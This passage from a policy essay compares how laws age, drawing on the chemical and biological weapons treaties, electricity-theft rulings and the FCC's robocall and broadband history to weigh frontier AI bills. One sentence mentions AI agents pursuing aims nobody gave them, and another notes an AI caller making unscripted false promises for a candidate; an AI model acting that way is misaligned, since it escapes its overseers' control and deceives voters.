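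*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes the proposal as "built to adapt as the technology changes". An agency can update the standards it sets, but neither the release nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison explains who could change the definition of a frontier model under SAFE or MONITOR. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a layered solution, with a general definition in the statute and a detailed one that an agency can update. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal was more rigid. It required testing of any system above a set amount of training compute, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported.

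Opponents of AI-specific laws expect any definition of AI to lock in the assumptions of the year it was written. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), for example, takes its definition from a 2020 statute. That statute, passed two years before ChatGPT, describes machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". A court could probably stretch this to cover a chatbot. It would be harder to cover an AI agent that pursues an aim nobody gave it, even though such agents are among the main reasons for the new bills. Changing the borrowed definition would take another act of Congress.

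State bills have had similar trouble. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* describes a New York bill that defined AI in nearly the same words as the 2020 statute, although its provisions on the theft of trained models were clearly aimed at generative AI. A New Mexico bill did cover generated content, but it required developers to disclose the "factors in the data" used to produce an output. A company can identify those factors for a tool that scores loan applicants, but it can hardly do so for a chatbot trained on billions of web pages.

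The same paper questions whether evaluations are reliable enough for these laws to depend on them so heavily. Evaluators can check a tool that predicts loan defaults against old loans with known outcomes. A general-purpose model has no single task to check, so evaluators test broad abilities, often with multiple-choice questions, and the scores may be poor predictors of how the model performs in real work. This objection is weaker for frontier bills than for general AI laws, because safety testers can test for a narrower ability, such as breaking into a computer network. But a model that fails the test may still succeed with better tools or more attempts.

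Some legislators would go much further. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a proposal to permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The SAFE draft is milder. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months. At the current pace, AI time horizons would double five times in that period.

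## The case for layered mandates, and the case that wording matters little

Supporters of layered mandates think a legislature can have both a durable law and clear rules if it puts the technology-specific rules in a subordinate text. Sceptics think all drafters overrate their work, because courts, budgets and politics decide what an institution does, however its mandate is worded. The treaties against chemical and biological weapons are a good test of both views, because they ban weapons in almost equally broad terms but only the chemical treaty also has a list of chemicals and inspectors.

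### A ban by purpose, inspections by list

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, has 193 members and is implemented by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The general purpose criterion in Article II treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. A chemical is toxic if its chemical action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, whatever its origin. A tank of chlorine at a waterworks is therefore legal, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an army intends to release it over a town.

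Inspectors can't work from intentions alone, since a great many factories handle toxic chemicals. The treaty therefore has an annex with three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or their ingredients. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that also have substantial peaceful uses, with those that industry uses most widely in Schedule 3. Members must declare certain activities with listed chemicals, and the OPCW inspects the sites. The OPCW's *Science for Diplomats Annex on Chemicals* (2019) states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The ban depends on the purpose a chemical is meant for, while declarations and inspections depend mainly on whether the chemical is listed.

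The two layers also have different amendment procedures. To change Article II, members would have to hold a special conference, adopt the change with no votes against, and then ratify it. A change to a schedule needs no ratification. One member proposes it, the director-general evaluates it, and the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body, makes a recommendation. The recommendation stands unless a member objects within 90 days, in which case the yearly conference of all members decides.

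### From Salisbury to the schedules

Novichoks are nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed from the 1970s. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but kept them out of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) negotiations. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz 2020) explains that they feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new kind of nerve agent to anyone who might want one. A general ban avoids this problem because it can cover a weapon without anyone describing it publicly.

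Vil Mirzayanov, who had worked in the Soviet programme, later published chemical structures in a book. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered the subject in 2011, but the schedules stayed as they were. According to *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022), the Board had no information that could confirm the claims.

On 4 March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement. An OPCW team collected samples at Britain's request, and in April the organisation confirmed the identity of the chemical, which was not in any schedule. In nearby Amesbury that June, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle containing the same agent, and died.

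The general purpose criterion covered both poisonings from the start, so they counted as a use of chemical weapons without any amendment, and the OPCW could investigate once Britain asked. But its inspectors had no routine way to look for the agent beforehand, because a laboratory could make small amounts without its government having to declare the work. After the listing, governments had to give the location and details of facilities that make listed Novichoks, declare each year's planned activities in advance, and admit inspectors. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes are exempt, although an assassination would take far less than that.

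Guatemala raised the idea of amending the schedules in April 2018, and two weeks later Russia asked the director-general to draft a change. The procedure starts only when a member makes a formal proposal, which the United States, Canada and the Netherlands did jointly in October. Russia answered in November with a package of five proposals. The Executive Council backed the joint proposal in January 2019 and rejected the Russian package in February, largely because one of its five groups of chemicals did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia then objected to the joint proposal within the 90 days, which sent the matter to the full conference. Russia dropped the disputed group in September, and the conference adopted both sets of changes by consensus on 27 November 2019. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives 7 June 2020 as the date they took effect.

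The repair time was just under 20 months from the OPCW's confirmation in April 2018 to adoption, and just under 26 months to entry into force. Measured from the Advisory Board's review in 2011, adoption took more than eight and a half years. The shorter figure fits the definition of repair time better, since the board had only a suspicion in 2011, but it makes the treaty look more responsive than it was, because some members had known about the agents for two decades and had chosen not to propose listing them. The amendment procedure itself took only about 13 months, from the first formal proposal to the vote. That is fast for a treaty but slow relative to AI progress, since time horizons would double between three and four times in 13 months at METR's current rate.

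The delay may also have let some evidence go undeclared. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, Novichoks originated. Costanzi and Koblentz pointed out that members would not have to declare a facility they had dismantled before the listing took effect.

### How long a list should be

The joint proposal listed two families of Novichoks instead of single chemicals. Each family has a fixed core with four places where a chain of up to ten carbon atoms can attach. Kelle counts 879 possible chains, leaving out those that contain rings, and estimates that each family includes about 300 billion chemicals. Russia objected that some of them might be barely toxic, and its own proposals for the same families covered seven chemicals.

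This very broad coverage caught hardly any harmless activity, because there was hardly any to catch. The Advisory Board found no commercial source or current use for any of the families it reviewed. But almost any computing technique that drafters of AI rules could list has mostly ordinary uses, so a broad entry would cover thousands of harmless products.

The new listing covered 300 billion chemicals but still had gaps. In August 2020, less than three months after it took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that was not on any schedule. The OPCW found that the poison combined features of two of the new entries. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned in April that one entry named a single compound and left out its close relatives, and that another family Mirzayanov described was missing altogether. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete.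 That is a fair criticism of the schedules but a weaker one of the layered design, because the criterion still banned Navalny's poison and the gap affected only what members had to declare.

### The same ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which states agreed in 1972, has the broad layer and almost nothing below it. Article I bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, whatever their origin or method of production. This wording has aged well. In August 2026 the chair of talks on the treaty cited reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses never seen in nature. A state that made such a virus as a weapon would break Article I as written, even though its drafters wrote it half a century before anyone could design a virus this way.

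But the treaty has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect or its allies may hold a veto. Talks on a binding protocol to strengthen the treaty began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001. In 2022 members set up a working group that operates by consensus and covers seven topics, including verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), part of a series of daily reports from the talks, names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. At the August session the United States also questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the text on verification.

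The American position is unclear. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment article, describes the announcement as a marked change of tone from a country that had resisted many earlier proposals.

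By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed 93.5% of the draft report, at least informally. They had settled almost all the passages on verification, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But these passages only describe what later discussions of verification might cover, and none of the agreed text binds any country unless all members accept the whole report. The group's last five working days are 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference that created the group, warned that "the whole process risks imploding" without agreement.

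Fixing the lack of an inspectorate has therefore taken at least 25 years, counting only from the collapse in 2001, and even full success in December would not complete the repair. The fault lies in the treaty's powers, since its subject matter has needed no repair.

Supporters of layering can fairly say that the chemical treaty is enforceable because it has a lower layer that inspectors can use. But the comparison with the biological treaty doesn't prove that the list made the difference. States negotiated the chemical treaty as the Cold War was ending, and gave it an agency and a budget as well as schedules. Biology is also harder to inspect, because a few cells can grow into a large stock within days, and lists of dangerous pathogens have problems too. CBW Events adds that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators had feared, and gives the biological treaty much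 of the credit, so a broad ban without inspectors may still have done some good.

### Layers for AI

The EU AI Act already has some layers, since the European Commission can change certain thresholds through secondary legislation called delegated acts. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding layers gradually for frontier AI. Lawmakers would first require developers to follow broad principles, such as keeping their systems safe and secure. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor how developers did this, and would replace principles with specific rules as they learned which practices worked. The chemical treaty could include detailed lists from the first day because states had been making nerve gas for decades, but nobody has comparable experience with frontier models.

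Schuett and colleagues say the plan assumes that developers are best placed to devise safety practices, even though their incentives differ from the public's, and that regulators are better at judging those practices than at writing detailed rules. If those assumptions fail, they accept that a regime with more rules might be preferable. They also believe that regulators have limited expertise today, and urge governments to build it up quickly. The plan could easily fail without that expertise, because a regulator without experts can at least check whether a company has followed a detailed rule, but can hardly judge whether a system is "safe".

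Another good argument for putting the list of hazards in the lower text is that legislators often worry about the wrong hazard at first. When steam trains were new, the authorities feared that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, but overlooked the danger of exploding boilers. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser tell this story in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, and want AI rules that regulators revise continually as they learn. They concede that this is difficult, because rules are hard to agree on and institutions tend to prefer stability.

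That concession matters because a text that is easy to amend on paper may still go unamended. The chemical schedules had a shortened amendment procedure from the beginning, but members completed no amendments for 23 years, and it was an attack in a British city that prompted them to start one. Layering also moves decisions away from elected legislators, which would trouble Ohm, who wants a new vote whenever a surveillance law would apply to a new technology. A layered mandate needs someone with a duty to review the list on a schedule, and probably a default that applies if they don't.

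### Stolen electricity

Those who think wording matters little point out that courts can read the same words in opposite ways. In the 1890s, German prosecutors charged people who had tapped electricity with theft, which the criminal code defined as taking a movable thing. The Reichsgericht, Germany's highest court, held in 1896 and 1899 that electricity was not a thing, so taking it was not theft. The legislature passed a special statute on the theft of electrical energy in 1900, less than four years after the first ruling.

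Some twenty years later a dentist in The Hague tampered with his meter to get free electricity. The Dutch code covered taking away "goods", which lawyers had understood to mean tangible objects. According to Leenes (2019), in *Of Horses and Other Animals of Cyberspace*, the Supreme Court reasoned in 1921 that the provision was meant to protect a person's assets. Electricity has value, and people can control, transfer and accumulate it, so the court treated it as a good and the Netherlands needed no new statute.

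Both countries ended up punishing the theft of electricity, although Germany left it unpunished for a few years. Their similar codes produced opposite rulings, which suggests that the choice of words did not decide the cases. The example is strong but narrow, because it concerns criminal law, which courts usually read strictly so that people can know in advance what is a crime. Dutch scholars were divided over whether the Dutch ruling respected that principle. Judges interpreting a regulator's powers may feel more or less free, depending on the country and the decade.

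The later Dutch cases give less support for relying on judges to keep old law up to date, because interpretation spared the legislature a vote but left the law's reach contested for a long time. In 1982 the Supreme Court used its 1921 reasoning about electricity to treat money in a bank account as a good. The next year an appeal court applied that reasoning to source code that a programmer had taken from a former employer. In 1995 and 1996 the Supreme Court reversed course on data, because the owner of a PIN code or a file still has it after someone copies it. Then in 2012 it held that a mask and an amulet in the online game RuneScape could be stolen, since only one player can have them at a time. Each ruling is sensible, but anyone who copied files in the 1980s had to guess whether that was theft, and after 2012 courts had to decide case by case whether particular data was more like electricity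 or more like a file.

### Drift and conversion

The political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen called these patterns drift and conversion in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010). The rules stay the same in both. Drift occurs when their effect changes because circumstances have changed, and conversion occurs when people put them to a new use, often by exploiting ambiguity. The chemical schedules drifted while states kept quiet about Novichoks, and the Dutch court converted a law about goods into one about assets.

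Mahoney and Thelen also describe two kinds of change in the text itself. Displacement replaces old rules with new ones, and layering adds new rules beside the old. (Their "layering" is a process of change over time, unlike a layered mandate, which is a design.) They expect the kind of change to depend on how easily opponents can block change and how much discretion people have in applying the rules.

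| | Little discretion in applying the rules | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents can easily block change | Layering | Drift |
| Opponents cannot easily block change | Displacement | Conversion |

The biological treaty is a good example of drift, since its terms are broad and any member can block a change to fix them. Germany's electricity statute was layering in their sense. Legislators placed it beside the old law of theft because the judges had allowed themselves no discretion in interpreting that law.

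The OPCW has also practised conversion. The chemical treaty doesn't mention terrorists, yet in December 2001, three months after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Executive Council set up a working group on terrorism. During the war in Syria, the organisation created a fact-finding mission and later a team to identify attackers, though the treaty doesn't explicitly provide for either. Some members accept these bodies more readily than others.

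After Navalny's poisoning, by contrast, members had clear authority and mostly left it unused. The OPCW had a team ready to visit Russia, but the visit never took place. Britain and 44 other members put formal questions to Russia in October 2021, and Russia replied with many documents that did not address them. The treaty also lets one member demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but in Kelle's account no member had taken that step. Kelle doubts that it would have proved who was responsible and expects that it would have divided the members further. Those may be good reasons, but they are political, and better drafting would not have removed them.

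Funding also limits what institutions can do. In the biological weapons talks, delegates have argued over a trust fund to help poorer members. India recalled that contributions were compulsory in the original plan and became voluntary in the search for consensus. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, warns that new mechanisms will matter only if members have the resources, expertise and political support to use them.

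The sceptics go too far, however, if they conclude that wording hardly matters. In Mahoney and Thelen's scheme, discretion is one of the two conditions, and it depends partly on how tightly the rules are drafted. The weapons treaties also suggest that wording about powers matters more than wording about subject matter. In Salisbury, the subject-matter wording made little difference because a ban by purpose already covered the attack. But the wording about powers made a large difference, since even governments with the political will to inspect can't send inspectors from an agency that doesn't exist.

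### Questions that evidence can settle

Supporters of neutral, AI-specific and layered mandates disagree with one another, and with the sceptics, about five matters of fact.

| Question | Evidence for "yes" | Evidence for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Does text that names a technology trap its regulator? | A court or the agency itself finds that it has no power over a newer service that causes the same harm, and the fault lasts for years | The agency reaches the newer service under the existing text, or loses just as often when it relies on broad clauses |
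| Does broad text carry a body into new fields? | The body makes binding rules for a new technology without an amendment, and members obey them | Members dispute its reach, or it has the authority and does nothing |
| Does a technique track a hazard? | Most dangerous work uses the named technique, and most work with the technique is dangerous | Serious hazards arise by other means, or regulators keep exempting harmless uses |
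| Can legislators keep a definition of AI current? | They or a regulator update it before models outgrow it | It covers the wrong models for years while those with the power to update it wait |
| Do general regulators act on AI? | They bring cases or issue orders about documented AI harms under older law | The harm and the authority are both clear, and no case follows |

Supporters of neutral mandates expect "yes" to the questions about trapped regulators, broad text and general regulators, and "no" to the other two. Supporters of AI-specific mandates would mostly reverse these answers, though many would admit that an old list of technologies can trap a regulator and ask only for a newer list. For layering, the most important question is the one about keeping a definition current, and how this is done matters as much as whether it is done. If the legislature itself amends a statute in time,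 that is evidence against the need for a lower-level text.

The sceptics give little weight to a "yes" or "no" in any single case, because one agency's success may be due to its budget or its chair. They predict that the pattern of answers across cases will not follow the wording. The best tests of this are cases where only the wording or only the circumstances change, such as similar incidents that fall under differently worded laws, or an agency whose leadership changes while its statute stays the same. If that agency acts under one government and stops under the next, the wording can't explain the difference.

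## Whether a law that names technologies traps its regulator: the FCC

People who want technology-neutral mandates often point to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, as an agency held back by its own statute, the Communications Act of 1934. The Act opens with a broad purpose, to give the whole country rapid and efficient wire and radio service at reasonable charges. But it grants powers in separate parts, called titles, most of which cover one kind of service.

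| Title | What it covers | What the FCC may do |
|---|---|---|
| I | All interstate communication by wire or radio | Very little directly |
| II | Common carriers, such as telephone companies | Require fair prices, forbid unreasonable discrimination, make carriers connect to one another |
| III | Users of the airwaves, such as broadcasters | Grant, renew and revoke licences |
| VI (since 1984) | Cable television | Limit what local governments demand of cable companies, and regulate some prices and channels |

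A common carrier is a business, such as a railway, that must serve all customers on fair terms. When a new service appears, the FCC has to decide which title it belongs to, and that decision determines nearly everything else about how the service is regulated. A service that fits only Title I has almost no obligations to the agency.

### Cable television

Cable operators in the 1950s used tall antennas to pick up distant television stations and sent the pictures to homes by wire. In 1959 the FCC concluded that they were neither common carriers under Title II, because the operator rather than the customer chose what went down the wire, nor broadcasters under Title III, because they sent nothing over the air. The agency asked Congress for limited powers over them. In 1960 the Senate sent a bill back to committee by one vote, and it died there.

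By 1966 the FCC had decided that it could regulate cable without a new law. It claimed authority over all cable systems, arguing that a company importing stations from another city could ruin local broadcasters, for whom the Act did make it responsible. In *United States v. Southwestern Cable* (1968), a dispute about San Diego cable companies that carried Los Angeles stations, the Supreme Court agreed that the FCC could regulate cable as far as this was "reasonably ancillary" to its duties towards broadcasting. Lawyers call this power ancillary jurisdiction.

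The FCC's authority over cable had limits. In 1979 the Supreme Court struck down FCC rules that made cable companies open some of their channels to the public, because the rules treated the companies as common carriers. Congress gave cable its own title in the Communications Act in 1984, so fixing the law took 25 years, counting from 1959.

That is strong evidence that a law organised by technology can leave its regulator stuck, though for the last 16 of those years the FCC could at least protect broadcasters from cable. It did so eagerly, and many of its rules kept cable companies from competing with television stations. An agency whose authority over a new technology comes only from its duties towards an old one has a legal reason to treat the new one as a threat, which is an underrated problem with ancillary jurisdiction.

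### Broadband

By the 1970s, companies were attaching computers to telephone lines. In its 1980 *Computer II* decision, the FCC separated basic service, which moves a customer's information without changing it, from enhanced service, in which a computer acts on the information. A telephone call was basic service, and voicemail was enhanced service. The FCC continued to regulate basic service under Title II and left enhanced service unregulated.

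Congress drew much the same line in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. "Telecommunications" means sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. An "information service" offers the ability to do things such as store, process or retrieve information by means of telecommunications. A company that sells telecommunications to the public is a common carrier "regardless of the facilities used".

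Those last words complicate the usual story about the FCC, because the 1996 definitions describe functions, much as a technology-neutral mandate would. Broadband was hard to classify because it performs both functions, not because Congress had named copper wires. It carries data unchanged, but the provider also looks up the addresses of websites and may store copies of popular pages nearby. Lawyers had to argue whether those extras were part of carrying the data or made all of broadband an information service.

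| Year | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | FCC, Republican majority | Cable broadband is an information service |
| 2005 | Supreme Court, *Brand X* | The FCC's reading is permissible |
| 2010 | D.C. Circuit, *Comcast* | Ancillary jurisdiction does not cover an order against blocking |
| 2014 | D.C. Circuit, *Verizon* | The FCC cannot impose common-carrier duties on an information service |
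| 2015 | FCC, Democratic majority | Broadband is a telecommunications service |
| 2017 | FCC, Republican majority | Broadband is an information service |
| 2024 | FCC, Democratic majority | Broadband is a telecommunications service |
| 2025 | Sixth Circuit | Broadband is an information service |

In *Brand X* the justices divided six to three over what it means to "offer" something. Justice Thomas, for the majority, thought a cable company might offer transmission only in the sense that a car dealer offers an engine, as a component of the finished product. Justice Scalia replied that a pizzeria that brings pizzas to people's houses offers delivery, even if it denies doing so. The majority found the word ambiguous, and under the *Chevron* doctrine of 1984 courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The majority therefore accepted the FCC's reading without ruling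 that it was the better one, which left the FCC free to change its reading later.

Two incidents from those years come close to a controlled comparison. In 2005 the FCC investigated Madison River, a North Carolina telephone company, for blocking Vonage, which sold cheap calls over the internet. Madison River's customers used DSL, broadband over telephone lines, which the FCC still placed under Title II. The company agreed to stop and to pay $15,000. In 2007 users found that Comcast, the country's largest cable company, was blocking or delaying BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. The FCC ordered Comcast to stop in 2008. But cable broadband fell under Title I, and in April 2010 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, threw out the order because the FCC hadn't tied it to any specific duty in the Act.

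Both companies had interfered with a lawful use of the internet, and Republicans chaired the FCC both times. The most important legal difference was how the FCC had classified each company's service. The comparison isn't perfect, since Madison River settled and no court tested the FCC's authority over it, but few cases show more clearly how a mandate can fail to cover a hazard because it occurs over a different kind of wire.

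The FCC tried again in December 2010, this time relying on a section of the 1996 Act about encouraging broadband. In *Verizon*, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the section gave the agency some power but struck down its bans on blocking and unreasonable discrimination. Those bans imposed the duties of a common carrier, and the Act forbids the FCC to treat a company as a common carrier unless it sells a telecommunications service. To impose the bans, the FCC had to reclassify broadband as a telecommunications service.

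The FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015 under Tom Wheeler, who later proposed a separate agency for AI. A Republican majority reversed the decision in 2017, and a Democratic majority restored it in April 2024. All three votes were 3 to 2 along party lines. In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied that ruling and held that broadband is an information service.

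The classification therefore changed four times after 2002, three times by FCC vote and once by court order, while Congress left its 1996 definitions unchanged. The repair time, counted from the *Comcast* ruling of April 2010, is already more than 16 and a half years.

Many Republicans would say the law has no gap to repair. The 1996 Act also made it national policy to keep the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", and on their reading Congress never meant the FCC to regulate it. The FCC's reach over broadband is clearly contested, but whether broadband is a gap in the law depends on which of the Act's purposes one takes more seriously, and the text doesn't settle that.

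The Act's wording made the FCC's reversals possible, because every important power depended on one choice that the text left ambiguous. But the agency changed course when its majority changed, while the text stayed the same, which partly supports those who think wording matters little. If the Act had simply let the FCC forbid blocking by anyone who carries communications, a new majority could still have repealed the ban, but nobody would have spent twenty years arguing about whether looking up an address counts as processing information. The European Union's telecoms law already covered all networks. Its legislators still had to pass a new open-internet regulation in 2015, but the EU has had no comparable fight over which networks that regulation covers.

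*Loper Bright* probably weakens broad mandates more than narrow ones, because broad mandates depend more on an agency's freedom to reinterpret them. Under the ruling, Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for instance with a word like "reasonable". A legislature that wants general wording to last would now be wise to say explicitly who gets to apply it to new cases.

The FCC is still strong where it is clear which title of the law covers a company's service. Bode, a writer for the technology site Techdirt, reported that the Supreme Court voted 8 to 1 in June 2026 to back the FCC's attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon over the sale of customers' location data. The fines rested on a duty that Title II places on telephone carriers. An app developer who sold the same data would not have that duty and would fall under the Federal Trade Commission instead.

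### Two phrases in one robocall law

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) is a cleaner test of wording, because two phrases side by side in it have aged very differently. According to the FCC, a caller generally needs the recipient's prior consent to use either an automatic telephone dialling system ("autodialer") or an artificial or prerecorded voice.

Congress defined an autodialer as equipment that can store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and dial them. Such machines were a nuisance in 1991, when they could ring every line in a hospital one after another. Callers later moved to stored lists of customers, and the FCC tried to adapt. In 2015 it ruled that a device counted as an autodialer even if it needed added software to work as one. The D.C. Circuit rejected this in 2018 because it would make every smartphone an autodialer.

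The Supreme Court ended the argument in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid had sued under the TCPA after receiving text messages warning of logins to a Facebook account he didn't have. Facebook answered that its system sent messages to stored numbers, and the justices unanimously agreed that an autodialer must use a random or sequential number generator. They too worried that a broader definition would cover ordinary smartphones. A company can now avoid this part of the law by working from a list, which it would usually prefer to do anyway. Separate do-not-call rules still limit marketing.

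More than five and a half years later the definition hasn't changed. Whether it has a gap depends on the purpose one reads into it. The law still stops machines from dialling at random, if that was what Congress wanted, but if the aim was to spare people automated messages, much of the nuisance now falls outside the definition. Callers also keep testing what it covers. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) includes a request from Joe Shields that the agency treat a texting system as an autodialer if a person does nothing except click "send" on thousands of messages an hour.

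Florida's attempt at broader wording shows why legislators hesitate to use it. A state law that took effect three months after *Duguid* covered automated systems for the "selection or dialing" of numbers. Many lawsuits followed. In 2023, less than two years after the law took effect, the legislature in effect conceded that it was too broad by changing "or" to "and" and adding other limits.

The words "artificial or prerecorded voice" have covered new technology much better. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden suggested that they skip the primary. Eighteen days later, the FCC ruled that the TCPA covers AI-generated voices. Congress wasn't thinking about neural networks in 1991, but a synthetic imitation of a president's voice is artificial in any ordinary sense of the word.

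Both phrases name a technology, so the choice between neutral and specific wording can't explain why one lasted. A better explanation is that "artificial voice" describes what the person who answers the telephone hears, while the autodialer definition describes a component inside the caller's machine. Engineers often replace components, but a caller who wants to deceive or persuade people by voice has to use a voice. Describing what the listener hears also makes the wording apply fairly evenly to AI and older methods. In 2020, robocalls that didn't need AI falsely warned people in majority-Black areas about voting by mail, and two men received a fine of about $5.1 million for them under the same Act, according to Swenson (2026) in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*.

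The phrase still leaves some uses of AI uncovered. A text message that an AI system writes and sends to a stored list has no voice and, after *Duguid*, usually involves no autodialer, so neither trigger applies. Such a message is the real-world counterpart of the e-mails in the son's style. The FCC's $6 million fine against Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the Biden call, relied on a different law, which bans falsifying caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm and would have applied equally to a human mimic.

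The FCC's 2024 ruling is also less secure than it looked. A year later the Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin Chiropractic Offices v. McKesson* (2025), which concerned another dated phrase in the TCPA, "telephone facsimile machine". The FCC had said that the phrase doesn't cover online services that deliver faxes as e-mail, and the lower courts had treated that reading as binding. The Supreme Court held that a district court hearing a private lawsuit must interpret the statute for itself, giving the agency's view only appropriate respect. A judge could therefore disagree with the FCC about AI voices, so companies can no longer treat its ruling as final, though such a disagreement seems unlikely because the statute's words fit AI voices so naturally.

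### Loosening the rule without changing the Act

The FCC can also weaken this protection without Congress, because the TCPA lets it exempt some calls to cellphones. On 31 August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let all political callers use artificial or prerecorded voices, including AI-generated ones, without the recipient's consent. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) lists the proposed conditions: no more than three calls to a line in 30 days, an automated way to opt out, and a do-not-call list for each caller.

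Club for Growth's best argument is that the law already permits such calls to landlines under the same conditions, following a 1992 FCC order. Treating cellphones differently made more sense when people paid by the minute for incoming calls. The group also says that AI would let it speak to voters in more languages. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three active commissioners, told Swenson that the change would bring "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply, but Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that the FCC would be removing a major deterrent just before an election. As Swenson notes, the exemption could cover live conversations with AI models as well as recordings, and a model that improvises can make unscripted false promises on a candidate's behalf.

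The request was still pending on 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections. Whatever the outcome, it shows a weakness in layered mandates that their supporters seldom discuss. A regulator that can amend its rules quickly can remove a safeguard as easily as add one. The FCC also makes quick amendments for more ordinary purposes. *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes an order of 1 October that lets callers choose a single method for people to opt out, instead of having to accept any reasonable one. The order took effect on 25 November, less than two months later. The agency cannot change the autodialer definition, because it is in the Act itself.

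### The public interest standard

Part of the FCC's mandate is broader. Title III requires it to grant broadcasting licences where doing so serves the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", a phrase the Act never defines. In 1949 the FCC relied on it to adopt the fairness doctrine, under which stations had to cover controversial public issues and air opposing views. Although Congress hadn't changed the standard, the agency abandoned the doctrine in 1987 on the ground that it was against the public interest.

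The disputes of 2025 and 2026 are about what the FCC may use its authority over television stations for, not whether it has that authority. In September 2025 the chair, Brendan Carr, responded to a monologue by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. He reminded broadcasters of their public-interest duties and said that things could go "the easy way or the hard way". ABC suspended Kimmel's show the same day and brought it back within a week. Carr later opened a review of the licences of several ABC-owned stations, years ahead of schedule. The company sued, and according to Swenson it called the review unconstitutional and retaliation for content that President Trump dislikes. Law360's *Sen. Blumenthal Demands FCC Response To Inquiries* reports a senator's complaint that the agency's investigations of broadcasters have chilled free speech.

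Carr's defenders say that stations use public airwaves for free and owe something in return. That is true, and Democratic chairs have said it too. But vague wording makes the power hard to check. The Act forbids the FCC to censor broadcasts, yet a company that needs the agency's approval for a licence or a merger may give in before the FCC issues an order that a court could review. A narrower standard would give a chair less to threaten with. Bode, a harsh critic of Carr, adds that Carr claims sweeping power over media companies while saying that the agency lacks authority to protect consumers. If that is fair, the FCC's actions depend more on who interprets the mandate than on how it is worded.

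This is evidence about vagueness more than about technological neutrality, because the standard leaves the duty vague but applies it only to licensees. If Kimmel had delivered the same monologue on YouTube, the FCC would have had no licence to review. This limit also affects AI. In July 2024 the FCC proposed requiring broadcasters, cable and satellite companies to tell audiences when a political advertisement contained AI-generated material. The rule would not have covered the same advertisement on social media, and the Democratic majority that proposed it hadn't adopted it when Republicans took over in January 2025.

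### State AI laws

The Trump administration has since looked to the FCC for a much more ambitious purpose, to preempt, or override, state AI laws. The choice of agency puzzled people because the Communications Act doesn't mention AI. *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, from the communications policy advocacy group Public Knowledge, argues that the administration chose the FCC because it is the only federal agency with both the power to preempt state law and even vaguely relevant jurisdiction.

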